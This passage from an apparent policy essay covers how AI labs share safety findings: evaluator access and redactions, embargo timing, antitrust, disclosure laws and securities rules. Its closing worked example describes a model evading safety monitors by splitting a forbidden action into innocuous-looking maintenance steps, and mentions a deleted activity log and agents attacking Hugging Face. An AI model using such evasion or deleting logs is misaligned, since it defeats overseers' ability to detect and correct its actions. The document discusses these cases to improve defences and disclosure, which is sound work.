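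The exercise had a wider audience than the Forum's exchange because anyone could read the results. But the labs tested only models that customers were already using, so the tests came too late to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. To catch a problem before release, a lab would have to show a competitor its unreleased model, which it is much less likely to do.

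### Evaluators and the right to publish

An evaluator can look at unreleased models without a competing product to sell. It still depends on the lab for access, so the lab may be able to influence what the evaluator publishes. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications.

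The labs feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make leaks less likely, but it would also prevent one person from comparing two labs' current practices, which is among the most useful things an evaluator could do. Evaluators can also take precautions. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff use code names for unreleased models.

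Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and a week later it announced its arrangements.

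Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their reasoning. Reuters describes three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
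| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, but with redactions that they can publicly challenge |
| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers and office space, and their access is similar to that of the company's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions.

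SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. Because Anthropic will make that decision, SecureBio has a reason to review the chapter leniently. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by announcing in advance what an evaluator must do to reach the next tier and letting someone else judge whether it has done so.

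METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies give METR access to models and free use of them. Refusing payment doesn't remove the fear of losing that access. When METR and the research group Redwood investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction.

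### What a reader can learn about a redaction

A reader can sometimes find out what kind of information a lab removed, why, and whether the conclusions depended on it. It is much harder to tell how strong the removed evidence was, or whether it would have made the reader more worried or less.

Many redactions have had little effect on a report's conclusions. Sato, of METR, listed what was missing from its GPT-5 report: some details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about an earlier draft. None of this affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

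Evaluators can also judge a company's redactions. METR read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its review assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons. This is much more useful to readers than an unreviewed redaction, because someone outside the company has seen the removed text.

In November 2026 the redactions were much more serious. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration. But METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.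 METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the missing material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers would need that analysis to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

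Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that disclosing them could give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern about helping other labs is plausible, because a list of what speeds up AI research is capability research. But outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. The earlier test of good faith, showing the material to a competitor's safety team, doesn't work when the danger is that competitors will go faster.

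In an earlier case, Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the confidential text, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was equally consistent with 1.5. The difference mattered because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

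Labs could make redactions easier to interpret without revealing secrets. They could replace an exact number with a range, such as 1.8 to 2.1, let the evaluator state whether the hidden evidence strengthens or weakens the conclusion, and set a date for reconsidering each redaction. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, someone who had run a large risk assessment complains that evaluators must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. If labs instead had to justify each removal, they would probably remove less.

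### Setting an embargo

Computer-security researchers have well-established customs for delaying publication. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw warns the manufacturer first and sets a date for telling the public. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, and another 30 for users to install the fix if the manufacturer finishes it in time. If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows only seven days. The researcher usually publishes on the agreed date even if the manufacturer hasn't fixed the flaw, since otherwise the manufacturer could keep asking for more time.

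The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre show why an embargo also needs a plan for early release. Project Zero reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Many companies had to work on the repairs, and they agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and began to work out the reason, so the companies published on 3 January instead. Some smaller cloud companies and operating system developers had received no warning and had to start repairs in a hurry.

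A lab can estimate how long an embargo should last from repair times and the risk of a leak. Suppose it tells five other labs about a flaw. Each lab's repair time is exponentially distributed with an average of two weeks, and each has a 1% chance per week of leaking the information.

| Embargo | Chance that all five have finished | Chance of a leak during the embargo |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 54% | 19% |
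| 45 days | 81% | 27% |
| 90 days | 99% | 47% |

If the lab waits 90 days to publish, all five labs will almost certainly be ready, but there is nearly an even chance of a leak before then. It can do better by publishing as soon as all five have finished, or on day 90 at the latest. On average it would then publish after about 32 days, with a 20% chance of a leak before that. This removes more than half of the leak risk while giving every lab almost as much time to finish.

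The lab should also agree in advance to publish early if the information leaks, if another group announces the same finding, or if someone starts to exploit it. It might allow one extension, with a written reason and a new date. If no repair is possible, the lab should instead set a date to reconsider publication.

The lab can announce an embargo without revealing the flaw. In October 2026 METR reported that two outside researchers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Even without the details, this is useful to other labs, because they can look for weaknesses in their own monitoring systems.

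### What competitors may tell one another

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide customers or limit output, whatever their benefits, but they usually judge exchanges of information by their effects. The European Union has similar rules. An exchange of safety information is therefore unlikely to be illegal if it doesn't help the labs coordinate their prices or products.

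| What competing labs do | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a jailbreak | Low | Each lab still decides how to respond |
| Test one another's released models and publish the results | Low | Customers can use the results to compare products |
| Exchange a safety method | Usually low | The risk rises if they include costs or product plans |
| Exchange future prices or launch dates | High | They could use the information to compete less |
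| Agree to delay a model or limit its training | High | They would be limiting output |

A good motive wouldn't necessarily protect the labs in the last case. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that banned its members from competing on price because, it said, cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had decided that competition was good and the society couldn't exempt itself. Labs that agreed among themselves to stop training at a certain log-perplexity, as OpenAI has proposed, could face a similar objection. They would face much less legal risk if a government required the limit.

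Fear of prosecution can discourage even legal exchanges between labs. Felstead points out that Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination they permit. That December, the two federal competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also called for clearer legal protections for companies that share information responsibly.

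Felstead recommends new laws modelled on existing exceptions, together with guidance from regulators. American law already has several arrangements that could serve as models:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research. If the partners notify the government, anyone who sues successfully can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much.
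- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. Congress gave that law an expiry date, so a lab must check that it is still in force.
- The Department of Justice can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

A business review letter would be the easiest to get for a single exchange because it needs no new law, but a private company could still sue. In the European Union, an exemption for joint research covers competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25%. The largest labs might exceed that limit and would then have to show that their particular agreement does more good than harm.

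Labs can reduce the risk by having engineers send technical details through an intermediary such as the Forum, keep a record of what they sent, and leave out prices, customers and launch dates. Publishing the result later also helps, because an exchange that only the largest companies can use might put smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

### What labs have to disclose

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a fixed time. Frontier labs must now report incidents and publish some documents.

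| Law | Status in late 2026 | What the public receives | What authorities receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Documents similar to California's | Serious incidents within 72 hours |
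| The EU's AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, and serious incidents without undue delay |

Labs also need to check Illinois's SB 315, since complying with California's and New York's laws doesn't guarantee compliance with it.

California requires developers to publish a safety framework if they have revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must report to an authority within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries systemic risk. A model between the two thresholds can therefore fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk without counting as a frontier model in California.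 California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a lab has to add those operations before concluding that a model is exempt.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries if these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. Their initial report of a serious incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

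California lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe and explain each redaction as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the full text for five years. The EU's code lets companies leave sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards out of their public summaries. These rules cover a company's own documents, while an outside evaluator's right to publish still depends mainly on its contract.

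These duties in California, New York and the EU require a lab to explain how it manages risks and to report when something goes badly wrong. They generally don't require it to publish a new safety method, a failed experiment or a benchmark, so a lab could comply fully and still keep most of its useful safety research to itself.

Reporting an incident to an authority also doesn't make it public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so other labs may learn from them only through the anonymised summaries the state is due to publish from 2027. A lab that wants others to avoid the same accident has to tell them separately.

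### When investors are listening

Securities law adds a reason for caution, because news about a model can affect the price of a company's shares. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic plans to go public in November 2026, in what could be the largest share offering ever. Before an American offering, a company must not promote its shares outside the official documents. A safety paper like those the company has always published is unlikely to count as promotion, but an enthusiastic announcement about faster research might.

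Companies usually stay careful about what they publish for 25 days after a new listing, while dealers must still give buyers the prospectus. If Anthropic's offering went ahead as planned, that period was probably still running when the company published its pretraining losses on 4 December. Securities law can therefore make a lab more careful about how it publishes without preventing it from publishing.

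Once a lab's shares are publicly traded, Regulation FD bars it from giving important news selectively to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, unless they agree to keep it confidential. The rule doesn't generally cover a warning to another lab's engineers or a report to an evaluator. But those people could break insider-trading law if they used the information to trade shares, so the lab should tell them in writing that it is confidential.

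A listed company doesn't have to announce every important finding immediately, but it mustn't mislead investors with half-truths. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in 2024, when it held that silence alone doesn't break the main American rule against securities fraud. Leaving out a detail can make a published statement misleading, so a company must be careful about what it redacts. If it reported that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, its lawyers would have to ask whether investors also needed to know that the estimate was 1.97.

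This rule could make labs publish less, because a company that stays silent has less to defend in court. Tentative results are especially risky if investors might treat them as promises. The label proposed earlier for partial results would help, since it sets out the uncertainty and the failures next to the claim. Outsiders can also look for signs that a company is using securities law as an excuse, such as publishing encouraging results during a supposedly quiet period while withholding discouraging ones of the same kind.

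### Releasing one finding in three steps

Suppose the lab with the cheap monitor discovers why the monitor failed on the third model. The model splits a forbidden action into small steps, each of which looks like routine maintenance. The trick also defeats the lab's expensive monitor and would probably work on other companies' monitors. Their safety teams need to know about it, but somebody could train an agent to use it deliberately.

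The lab's lawyers first check whether the law requires it to report anything. California's definition of a serious incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, so the planted acts of sabotage don't count. The deletion of the activity log, which prompted the research, happened during real work, so it might count. If it does, the lab must report it within 15 days of discovering it, whatever the lab decides about publication.

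| Day | Recipients | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safety teams at five labs with similar monitors | A description of the trick, ten examples and a suggested repair |
| 7 | The public | A notice that some monitors have a weakness, with a promise to publish by day 90 |
| 30 | An outside evaluator | The repaired monitor and 200 acts of sabotage that its developers haven't seen |
| When all five labs are ready, or day 90 | The public | A paper and the evaluator's report |

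The lab chooses the five because they run similar monitors, so it includes one that doesn't belong to the Forum. The lab doesn't share its costs or launch plans, or ask the others to delay their products. Each lab decides for itself whether to keep using its monitor in the meantime.

The evaluator finds that the old monitor catches 60 of the 200 new acts and the repaired one catches 170. The repaired monitor's true detection rate is probably between 79% and 89%, so the repair works but is incomplete. The evaluator's contract lets it publish these figures without approval. At the lab's request, it removes the text of the 30 acts the repaired monitor still misses, but it states how many there are and that they include the most damaging ones.

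Four of the labs finish within 40 days, and the fifth on day 52. The lab publishes its paper that day. The paper explains the trick, the repair and both success rates, because developers can't protect anyone from a problem they haven't heard of. Researchers can apply for access to the 30 acts that still escape, and the lab will reconsider that restriction in six months.

The lab would have published on day 90 even if the fifth lab had still been working on its repairs, because waiting for one company would have left every developer outside the group exposed.
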